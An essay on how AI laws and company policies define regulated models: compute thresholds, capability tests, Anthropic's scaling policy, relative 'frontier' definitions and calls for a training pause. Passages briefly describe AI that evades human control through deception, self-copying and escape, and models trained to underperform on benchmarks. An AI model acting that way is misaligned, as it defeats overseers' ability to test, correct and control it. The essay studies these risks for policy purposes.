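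There are precedents for this in other fields. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates for society. The number of users determines which companies have to look for harm, though a large number is not evidence of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological assessment of a site only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a screening level.

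If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody may examine the model until it has caused harm. Heim and Koessler weigh this argument for a fairly low threshold against the burden on companies and regulators. When they wrote, in 2024, the most advanced models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold at 10^26 would cover only models beyond these, whose abilities would be the hardest to predict. A threshold at 10^25 would let governments check what companies said about their best existing models. One at 10^24 would give a wide margin of safety but would also cover many models that later proved harmless. They add that the threshold should be higher when the duties it triggers are stricter.

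They would also not base most AI law on training compute. Bias in a hiring tool depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. Rules on such matters should apply regardless of training compute, as should criminal law and liability for damage.

Anderljung and colleagues had partly set out the idea of a filter in 2023. They wanted risk assessments to determine how a developer could release a model, and they mentioned compute only as a way to decide which models to assess. Heim and Koessler made these separate roles explicit and drew the conclusion about the strength of the duties. They also added that a threshold is hard to get around and that outsiders can check compliance, two advantages missing from the 2023 list. Cloud companies, for instance, can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model.

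### Getting around the line, and moving it

Proponents argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because, with a given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Staying below the threshold therefore means giving up the ability the law is meant to regulate. If the law used a benchmark instead, a developer could train a model to do badly on that test while keeping the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler say that better algorithms don't count as evasion, because they are part of the field's normal progress. That is fair to developers, but better algorithms still allow more capable models below the threshold.

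Pistillo and colleagues, whose article appeared in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, are less confident and list several ways to get around a threshold. A company could train several models that each stay below the threshold and combine their outputs. It could also outsource some of the training, or rent computers in a country without such a rule. Disagreement over which operations to count also makes it possible for a company to understate its compute. The remedies they discuss include monitoring runs somewhat below the threshold and adding other criteria, such as benchmark results or cost.

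Christoph Winter, one of the article's four authors, had argued elsewhere that a rule based on a compute threshold would soon cover both too much and too little, so the article recommends giving regulators the power to update the threshold. In the United States, Congress could let an agency issue a new figure first and take public comments afterwards. A survey found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. Heim and Koessler suggest checking the threshold at least every couple of months, which is very frequent for regulation.

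Pistillo and colleagues add that compute could serve as evidence in court even if no law set a threshold. In a negligence case, a judge might treat the scale of a training run as one sign that the developer should have foreseen the harm. If a company had promised safety measures in line with a model's power, the model's training compute could help show whether the company had kept its promise.

The two later papers make the 2023 argument clearer and more careful, but they are not independent checks on it, because they come from a fairly small group of people who read each other's drafts. Heim is an author of both and had commented on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Heim, Koessler and Anderljung all belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Anderljung commented on Heim and Koessler's paper.

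All three papers rely on the assumption that the most capable models will keep needing a great deal of training compute. Anderljung and colleagues stated this explicitly, and wrote that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate their use and prepare defences. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. Pistillo and colleagues described one way the link could weaken. Developers can improve a model's performance by letting it use more compute each time it answers a question, and so match a larger model with less training. A threshold on training compute does not count this extra compute.

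## The case for defining regulated models by dangerous capabilities

Harm depends on what people can do with a finished model, or on what it does without human direction, whereas a count of training operations measures what the developer put into it. For this reason, some people wanted the law to define regulated models by their capabilities. They thought it should cover a model trained with 10^24 operations if that model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and exempt a model trained with 10^27 operations that can do nothing comparable. They saw compute as a stand-in for danger, which lawmakers should rely on only until they can measure danger directly.

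Anderljung and colleagues suggested a possible threshold of 10^26 operations in their appendix, but they based their main definition on capabilities so that regulation would stay clearly tied to its purpose of protecting the public. They wanted to regulate development only where the possible harm was so serious that remedies after the fact, such as lawsuits, would not be enough.

### Models that could be dangerous

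Their definition covers highly capable foundation models that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". By this they meant capabilities that could lead to significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or by accident. They conceded that it was unclear where to draw the line, and gave four examples of capabilities that might lie beyond it:

- letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons
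- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction from the user
- attacking computer systems with unprecedented skill, to the point of catastrophic harm
- evading human control by deceiving people and hiding what it is doing

The evidence behind these examples was uneven. For weapons, Anderljung and colleagues cited a group that had connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and reported that the model would sometimes plan and carry out workable syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. For hacking, they noted that models already helped people write and debug code, but that this skill might eventually help defenders more than attackers. For deception, they had mainly theoretical arguments. They thought it was unclear whether models would become deceptive, but that it would be rash to dismiss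 the possibility.

The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought no existing model was this dangerous, so a law limited to models that do have such capabilities would have covered no model in July 2023, including GPT-4. The word "could" allows a regulator to presume that the next generation of leading models qualifies until somebody shows otherwise, which Anderljung and colleagues considered prudent.

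The drawback is that "could" sets no minimum probability. If a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a planned model will be able to help a novice make a weapon, the definition doesn't settle whether that model is covered. In the appendix, the group narrowed the definition to models for which there is "good reason to believe" that they could be dangerous, but this still requires a judgement of probability and gives no threshold. In a paper from the same spring, Toby Shevlane and colleagues had defined frontier models partly by how close they were to the most capable existing models, which avoids this judgement.

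Anderljung and colleagues left narrow systems to other laws, but their definition also includes foundation models that other people could fine-tune to be severely dangerous in a single field. A regulator therefore has to test more than the product a company sells.

Somebody would have to decide which capabilities count. The group considered letting an expert regulator keep a list and revise it as technology and society changed. They expected the list to be too rigid in practice to keep pace with AI, and they feared the "regulatory creep" that made some people prefer a numerical threshold. Congress could limit the creep by specifying the factors the regulator must weigh. The group cited a US statute that does this for dangerous germs and toxins, requiring the health secretary to consider factors such as how contagious a germ is. For AI, one factor could be the scale and probability of the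 harm a model would cause beyond what would happen without it, perhaps scored on a scale like that of the UK's National Risk Register. The group expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". The comparison with germs is also limited, because officials can study a germ before they list it, whereas the group wanted developers to know before building a model whether it would be regulated.

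### What Altman told the Senate

Two months before that paper, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his opening statement, which The Washington Times (2023) reported, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities".

Senator Jon Ossoff said that any such law would need to define what it covered, and asked Altman to suggest a definition. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest, though he wasn't sure it was best. He added that the threshold would have to change, and could go up or down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He would prefer capability thresholds, which he called "harder to do, but I think more accurate". Under his proposal, Congress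 would decide which capabilities required a licence. Less capable models would come under a different framework, so that the law would not hold back start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects.

Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities he had in mind. Altman wanted to send a list later, but when pressed he named the ability to persuade or manipulate people, or to influence their behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He had earlier mentioned, in answer to Senator John Kennedy, a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape.

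The persuasion example shows why Altman called this approach harder. A few minutes later he told Ossoff that "these systems" could influence people in obvious and very nuanced ways. If so, a threshold worded as he had just proposed would have covered GPT-4. Yet he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful models that developers might build on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for what existing models could do. A workable threshold would have to specify how persuasive a model must be, and compared with whom. The biological example is easier to turn into a test because it names a result, although a textbook also helps a person who wants to create a pathogen. Altman said he was speaking off the cuff, but anyone drafting the law would have faced the same difficulty.

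His proposal to Kennedy called for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a set of tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. An agency can check the capabilities of a finished model, but it has to forecast them if it licenses the effort that produces the model.

### A threshold of capability "or resources like compute"

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model.

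The three founders mentioned compute because they thought tracking it, along with energy use, could help a great deal and gave some hope of making the plan workable. But they used only capability to describe the projects that regulators should leave alone. They wrote that companies and open-source developers should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and they considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies.

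So inspectors would use compute to find large projects, which they would inspect because of their capabilities. The post does not address cases where the two measures give different results, such as a dangerous model trained with little compute. It also suggests a collective agreement, backed by a new organisation, to limit the annual growth of frontier capability. That would require an agreed scale of capability, which the post does not propose.

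Altman had been publicly enthusiastic about licensing, but when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he and other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a "notable shift in posture" for some of them.

### Anthropic's combination of the two

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of promises about how it would train and release its models. The policy based precautions on what a model could do, and used training compute to decide when to test it. The company took the idea from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous capabilities.

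Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs:

| Level | What the models can do | Security required | Conditions for use or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly nothing catastrophic, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, published documentation, training to refuse harmful requests |
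| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or act autonomously at a low level | Thieves without a state behind them are unlikely to succeed, and states can do so only at significant expense | Expert testers try to obtain catastrophic help and fail, and the company monitors for misuse |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any model at ASL-3.

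Some of these definitions are much tighter than those in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anthropic described a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It measured the added risk of misuse against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The baseline excluded other companies' language models, so Anthropic could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. For autonomy, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

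A model also counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring it to that level with fine-tuning, tools or better prompts for less than 1% of its training cost. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million, which would make the limit $700,000. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not keep it at ASL-2, because Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly remove that training without exceeding the limit.

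Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Doubling the number of operations is enough to require a test if better methods have also halved the compute needed. The company also promised to test every three months, because fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without another large run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under this policy, a developer making that move would have tested at 4, 16 and 64 times GPT-3's compute, and more often after accounting for better methods.

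The fourfold interval works together with a safety buffer. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a gap of a factor of six in effective compute. If a model becomes dangerous at an amount D, the tests should start to give warnings at D/6. In the worst case, the company tests just below D/6 and finds nothing. The next test then comes at

4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67 D

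which is still below the danger point, and training can continue by another factor of 1.5 while the testers finish their work. The calculation depends on the size of the buffer. If the tests in fact gave only a threefold warning, the next one would come at 1.33 D, after the model had become dangerous.

After a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if the security measures for the next level were in place. Otherwise, it promised to pause and investigate. If the warning proved false, Anthropic would write better tests. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to its parameters and consider deleting them.

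Heim and Koessler's objections to effective compute matter less here than they would for a law, because Anthropic needed only to know when to test again. It could judge this during training from the model's loss on a fixed set of text, without agreeing on a measure with its competitors or revealing its methods to them.

A company's promise is also easier to change than a statute. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting a separate trust, and the policy could be loosened substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) shows that the policy had reached version 2.2 by May 2025.

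### Testing before the model is finished

The main objection to a capability definition is that nobody knows what a model can do until a developer has trained it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this as the most notable drawback of their approach, since a regulator would have to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it. A definition based on demonstrated capabilities would also discourage testing, because a company could stay outside the rules by not testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

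The usual reply, which appears in Anthropic's policy, is to test the model during training. A large run takes weeks or months, and the developer can save and test a copy of the model at any point. If the copy shows warning signs, the developer can stop training before the model is finished.

Anthropic acknowledged problems with this. A half-trained model hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that brings out many of its abilities, and its performance may not rise steadily with compute in the middle of a run. The company therefore promised to fine-tune the unfinished copies before testing them. Later, safety training can hide an ability, because a model may refuse a task it can do. Anthropic also wrote that no one could yet put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Tests can give strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but when they find none, the testers may just not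 have tried hard enough.

Different legal duties require evidence of dangerous capabilities at different times. If a developer must keep a dangerous model off the market, tests on the finished model are early enough. If the developer must pause training or protect the parameters from theft, tests during training are early enough. A duty that begins before training, such as getting a licence for the training run, requires a forecast of the model's capabilities, and researchers disagreed about how well anyone could forecast particular ones.

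Testing during training also leaves open who has to test. Anthropic could adopt this rule for itself because it knew it was building some of the most advanced models. A legislature could hardly require every developer to run weapons tests after each fourfold increase in compute, since a student who went from 10^18 to 4 × 10^18 operations would have to comply. It would need a simple way to exempt nearly everyone, and in 2023 the obvious choice was a compute threshold. That would bring the capability view close to Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the law should name capability or compute as its purpose and treat the other as a convenience.

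### The US order of June 2026

Companies still keep compute thresholds separate from measures of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act, relies on legal compute thresholds, but the company's own policy on severe risks, its Preparedness Framework, doesn't use them.

The US government has since adopted its own capability test. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites it as an example of the cyber abilities behind *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, which contains no compute figure, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities"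 of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE cites. Both steps are voluntary. Altman had wanted a capability threshold to trigger mandatory licensing, but the order rules out using the section to create it. The main objection to capability definitions has little force here, because officials get access shortly before release and can test the actual model instead of relying on a forecast.

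Of the four dangers that Anderljung and colleagues listed, the order's definition covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. Six companies later signed a voluntary accord with the White House, on 29 September, in which they promised to monitor their own models for biological and chemical threats as well (summarised in Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

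Outsiders can't judge how well the test works. The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or even confirm that a review had taken place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, Altman had disclosed that OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

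There is reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them, but this doesn't apply to the whole procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that US export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public threshold based on computing or capability and secret benchmarks for the models that meet it, so that developers can tell whether they face a review.

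Officials may already be using another kind of rough screen. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only US developers' top-tier products and exempt cheaper software, according to Semafor's *View*. If they are right, a model's standing among its competitors determines whether anyone runs the cyber benchmarks on it.

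## The case for defining regulated models by comparison with the most advanced ones

Under a relative definition, the rules apply to whichever models are most advanced, so nobody has to settle how dangerous a model must be to be regulated. In 2023 "frontier AI" became the usual name for those models. Between May and November, researchers, companies and two governments published at least six definitions of it, four of which compare a model with existing ones. The six definitions differed on whether GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was frontier AI.

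### How the label spread

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) loosely defined a frontier model as one that was "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and that differed from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. Its 21 authors, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities, and they expected extreme risks in the near term to be concentrated at the frontier. They reasoned that a more capable model offers more ways to cause harm, and that researchers understand a novel model less well.

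A model had to meet both conditions. An exact copy of GPT-4 would not have counted, because it would have been as capable as the best model but not new. Shevlane and colleagues also conceded that measuring "average capabilities" requires many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. A model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at biology could be at the frontier under one weighting and behind it under another.

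Seven of the 21 also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July. In it, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI mainly by its possible danger, as models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety and global security". They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU's draft AI Act already used it for a broader class of systems.

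On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises to the US government. Where the promises, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

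Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy such models. If the definition is read literally, no organisation could join, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing model. If each model is instead compared with those that existed when it was released, only a company that had at some point overtaken all the others could join. It is doubtful that all four founders had done so, so the Forum presumably meant something looser.

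The UK government used two definitions within two months. In April it had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding, and on 7 September it renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the chair, Ian Hogarth, attributed the change to "potentially significant frontier risks" but didn't define "frontier". At the time of the renaming, the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported that the term meant foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". O'Callaghan (2023) reported nearly the same words in *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*. The wording is so close to that of Anderljung and colleagues that the government probably took it from them, directly or indirectly.

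By October the UK government had dropped danger from the definition. It was preparing an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials wrote that they had built on definitions from civil society and companies. The Forum's definition is the closest in wording, so it was probably one of them. The UK changed "exceed" to "match or exceed", which brought in the best models already on the market. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

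The table compares the definitions, including one that only some of Anderljung's co-authors favoured:

| Definition (2023) | Capability | Novelty | Generality | Compute | Did GPT-4 count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Near or above the best existing models | Required | General-purpose models | Scale is one way to be different | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July, main definition | Could be severely dangerous | Not required | Foundation models | A first way to find candidates | No |
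| Anderljung and colleagues, July, minority view | Beyond existing capabilities | Required | Broad capabilities | More than any deployed system, as one option | Not after its release |
| White House commitments, 21 July | More powerful than the frontier | Only as greater power | Generative models, including image generators | None | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | Exceeds the most advanced models | Only as greater capability | Wide variety of tasks | "Large-scale", with no figure | No, read literally |
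| UK taskforce, September | Could be severely dangerous | Not required | Foundation models | None | Unclear |
| UK summit papers, by October | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Not required | Wide variety of tasks | None | Yes |

### Why a moving comparison appealed

Governments could define regulated models by comparison with the most advanced ones without knowing what the next models would do. In its summit introduction, the UK government wrote that models many times more powerful might soon appear, and that even their developers sometimes could not predict their capabilities. A list of dangerous capabilities would therefore have been partly guesswork, whereas officials could name the leading models of the time fairly easily.

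The American version suited companies because it did not apply to the products they were already selling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, pointed out that the promises would cover only the next generation of models. A company could therefore sign without admitting that its current product was dangerous, which probably made signing easier. CNAS (2023) regretted that the promises would not cover new systems no more capable than GPT-4 or, apparently, more specialised systems.

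Five of the eight promises, including the one on security, apply only to models "in scope". The companies promised to protect the unreleased parameters of those models from theft. This promise did not cover GPT-4, because a model had to be more powerful than GPT-4 to be in scope.

People learn what a model can do partly by using it, which is a better argument for the comparison than convenience. After a year on the market, a model has had many users trying things its developer never thought of, so officials who want to avoid surprises should look at the newest models first. This argument supports a duty to test and report on new models, but not relaxing the precautions on an older model that has turned out to be dangerous.

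### Using more compute than any deployed model

*Frontier AI Regulation* notes that some of its authors wanted to define frontier development as work aimed at novel and broad capabilities. A regulator could then identify the projects to watch without first judging how dangerous each model might be.

An aim is hard to prove, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested that rules could make this view precise by covering models that use more training compute than systems already deployed. If GPT-4 was the largest model in use in July 2023, and if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right, the threshold would have been about 2 × 10^25 operations. It would have risen whenever somebody deployed a larger model, without officials having to change it.

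A threshold tied to the largest deployed model rises as the leading developers spend more, and it stops covering developers who don't keep up. The group's other idea was a threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

A rule that covers only models trained with more compute than any already on the market can miss a real advance. If Gopher had been on the market, the rule would have left out Chinchilla, which was better but used no more compute.

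### What a leader's advance does to a follower

Suppose company A has deployed the largest model so far, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and company B plans to train one with 5 × 10^25. The table shows whether three possible rules would cover B's model as A deploys larger ones. The one-tenth rule is only an illustration.

| Date | A's largest deployed model | More compute than any deployed model | At least a tenth of the largest deployed model | Fixed threshold of 10^25 |
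|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 × 10^25 | Covers B | Covers B | Covers B |
| June | 10^26 | Does not cover B | Covers B | Covers B |
| June, a year later | 10^27 | Does not cover B | Does not cover B | Covers B |

B's plan is the same in every row. If B trains its model from March to July, then under the strictest comparison the project is regulated when it starts, but the finished model is not. A law would have to specify whether the comparison applies when training starts, when it ends or when the company releases the model. B also needs to know how much compute A used. OpenAI kept that figure secret for GPT-4, so a regulator would have to collect such figures and announce the current threshold.

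The rule would also affect how the companies compete. B can avoid the duties by waiting until A has released a larger model, which leaves A to pay for most of the testing. If A keeps its largest model for internal use, the threshold does not change, because only deployed models count.

A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after more advanced models appear. Exempting it from the rules makes sense only if society has since learned to cope with models that powerful. A purely relative definition exempts it once the leading models have advanced far enough, whether or not society has learned to cope.

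The Bletchley summit's scope had a milder form of this problem. According to the UK government's discussion paper, the summit would cover frontier AI and specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but not "sub-frontier foundation models". A general-purpose model with dangerous biological skills would therefore have dropped out of scope once newer models overtook it, even though a specialised tool with the same skills would have stayed in.

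### Comparing new models with ones known to be safe

The appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* describes another comparison that handles the follower better. The regulator starts from the most capable general-purpose models shown to lack dangerous capabilities, exempts every model expected to perform worse than these, and regulates those that exceed them.

In the example, if testers find that A's 10^26-operation model is harmless, B's smaller model is probably exempt too. If they find it dangerous, the line stays at 2 × 10^25 operations, the compute used for the last model that passed, and B's model remains covered. Whether B's model is regulated then depends on evidence about safety rather than on A's lead alone. Anderljung and colleagues liked that the line would move quickly as tests came in and that the range of regulated models would narrow as regulators learned more.

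They also saw serious difficulties. Someone has to predict which of two models will perform worse, and comparing their compute and data isn't enough if the smaller model uses a better algorithm. Any difference from the tested model might create a new risk, so the regulator would have to separate trivial differences from important ones. To do this, it would need details that are commercially sensitive and hard to interpret.

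Elsewhere in the paper, the group applied the same idea to jumps in capability. Safety standards could forbid large jumps, measured as a multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe and adjusted for better algorithms. The group did not propose a multiple. If it were four, and the largest model known to be safe had used 2 × 10^25 operations, the next model could use up to 8 × 10^25. If better algorithms had since halved the compute needed for a given result, the limit would be 4 × 10^25.

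### How wide the frontier should be

CSET and CNAS held workshops on a legal definition of frontier AI in the summer of 2023, with both supporters and sceptics of regulating it. Microsoft and OpenAI staff served as technical contributors. Toner and Fist published their own conclusions in a CSET article. Toner was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time, and Fist co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

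One paper compared defining frontier models as those at or beyond the current cutting edge with defining them as those above a certain level of risk. It described the risk-based definition as appealing, since risk is the reason to regulate at all, but argued that this definition would come to include models far behind the state of the art, which few people would call frontier. It called the first definition, which moves as the technology advances, more feasible.

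Their choice followed from the duties they had in mind. They thought licences, compulsory safety tests and detailed security rules were premature, partly because neither good practice nor the agencies were ready. The government could start by collecting information, with developers entering their most advanced models in a registry and reporting each model's training compute, size, test results and safety measures. Exempting a follower from this duty does limited harm, because the government has already learned something about models of that power from the leader. Exempting a follower would do much more harm if the duty were to protect a dangerous model from theft.

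Toner and Fist distinguish between "thin" and "thick" definitions of a moving frontier. A thin one includes only models of unprecedented capability or scale, as in the example rule that covers only models larger than any deployed one. A thick one also includes some models close behind the leaders, which avoids arguments about which of several similar models is best. Someone still has to decide how far behind a model may be, and Toner and Fist gave no figure. The UK's "match or exceed" definition is thin if read strictly, but officials treated it as thicker by naming three companies' models as examples.

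The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold affects how many models a regulator must oversee. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025 and cites a projection of 357 by 2030, with 239 above 10^26. In May 2026, Sexton counted only seven frontier models. A relative rule would keep the number of regulated models small, which is an advantage only if the hundreds it leaves out are reasonably safe. California, New York and the EU all chose fixed compute figures, although the EU can also designate models by their capabilities. Sexton would prefer definitions that officials can update and that are based on capability where possible.

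Toner and Fist expected compute thresholds to help draw a moving line, but not to be enough alone in the long run. They feared that strict duties would lead developers to count their operations in ways that kept them below the threshold. Similarly, many people in the United States have split large payments into smaller ones to avoid the rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. Workshop participants suggested supplementing compute with benchmark scores, the cost in money or energy, or how much society depends on a model.

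A law could combine these measures in two ways. It could set a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to bring in models that the threshold misses, which the regulator would have to find. Or it could cover many models and let companies claim an exemption, as US copyright law protects online services from liability if they remove infringing material on request. Small developers would then have to show that they qualify. In either case, Toner and Fist wanted the regulator to update the criteria regularly with expert advice, so changes would come by official decision and developers could get some notice.

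### What the voluntary commitments left undefined

The White House text of the July commitments does not mention training compute or say how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. Its list of named models is of little help in judging a new model that writes better code than GPT-4 but gives worse legal answers.

The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover every later model more powerful than GPT-4. If it refers to the time of each new release, they do not cover a model that is more powerful than GPT-4 but less powerful than a rival's latest release. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they could have faced this question for years. The text does not say who should decide it, which left each company to judge its own models.

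Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found other gaps. The companies did not say how they would decide whether to publicly release a model's parameters, or how safety test results would affect the decision to launch a model. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or hinder it.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House described the promises as a bridge to government action and mentioned that it was developing an executive order.

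A company can sign a vague promise and interpret it later, but an agency that demands reports has to be able to tell a company whether it must file one. A compute threshold could make that possible. In July 2023, a threshold somewhat above 2 × 10^25 operations would have covered nearly the same language models as the commitments. By public estimates, it would have excluded every released model and included much larger successors. A developer could have checked its plans against the number without knowing anything about its rivals. Because the estimate for GPT-4 was so uncertain, officials who wanted to be sure to exclude it had a reason to leave a wide margin. The executive order, which used the legal term "dual-use foundation model", set its main threshold well above that estimate.

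## The case for a legal ceiling on training compute

Under a reporting threshold, a company can train a model of any size as long as it informs the government. From March 2023, some people argued instead for a limit on training itself. They believed that nobody knew how to control models much more powerful than GPT-4, so tests on a finished model would come too late.

### The pause letter

About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared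 safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

FLI's letter contains no compute figure. It quotes OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and adds that this point has come. But FLI asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and a company planning a training run that April could not check whether it complied. It could not measure the power of a model it had not trained, and it could not compare compute instead because OpenAI had not disclosed how much GPT-4 used. David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, complained that there was little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium that had no details.

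FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on 12 April 2023, came closer to a measure. It said that a general-purpose system's training compute largely correlates with its capabilities and the size of its risks, and recommended that governments make access to large amounts of AI compute conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. Governments would monitor data centres, and software in the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, an idea for which FLI cited Shavit. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities. This was a permission system, since a developer who passed the assessment could train with any amount of compute.

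FLI did not specify how much compute counted as large, although it printed an estimate from Epoch AI that could have put a number on "more powerful than GPT-4". By that estimate, GPT-4 had used about eight times as much compute as the next largest model in the comparison, Google's Minerva. A pause at GPT-4's level would therefore have immediately stopped OpenAI from training larger models, while leaving Google considerable room to do so.

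### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for about 20 years, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he noted that the field had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also expected the first failure to kill everyone, so researchers would not be able to learn by trial and error.

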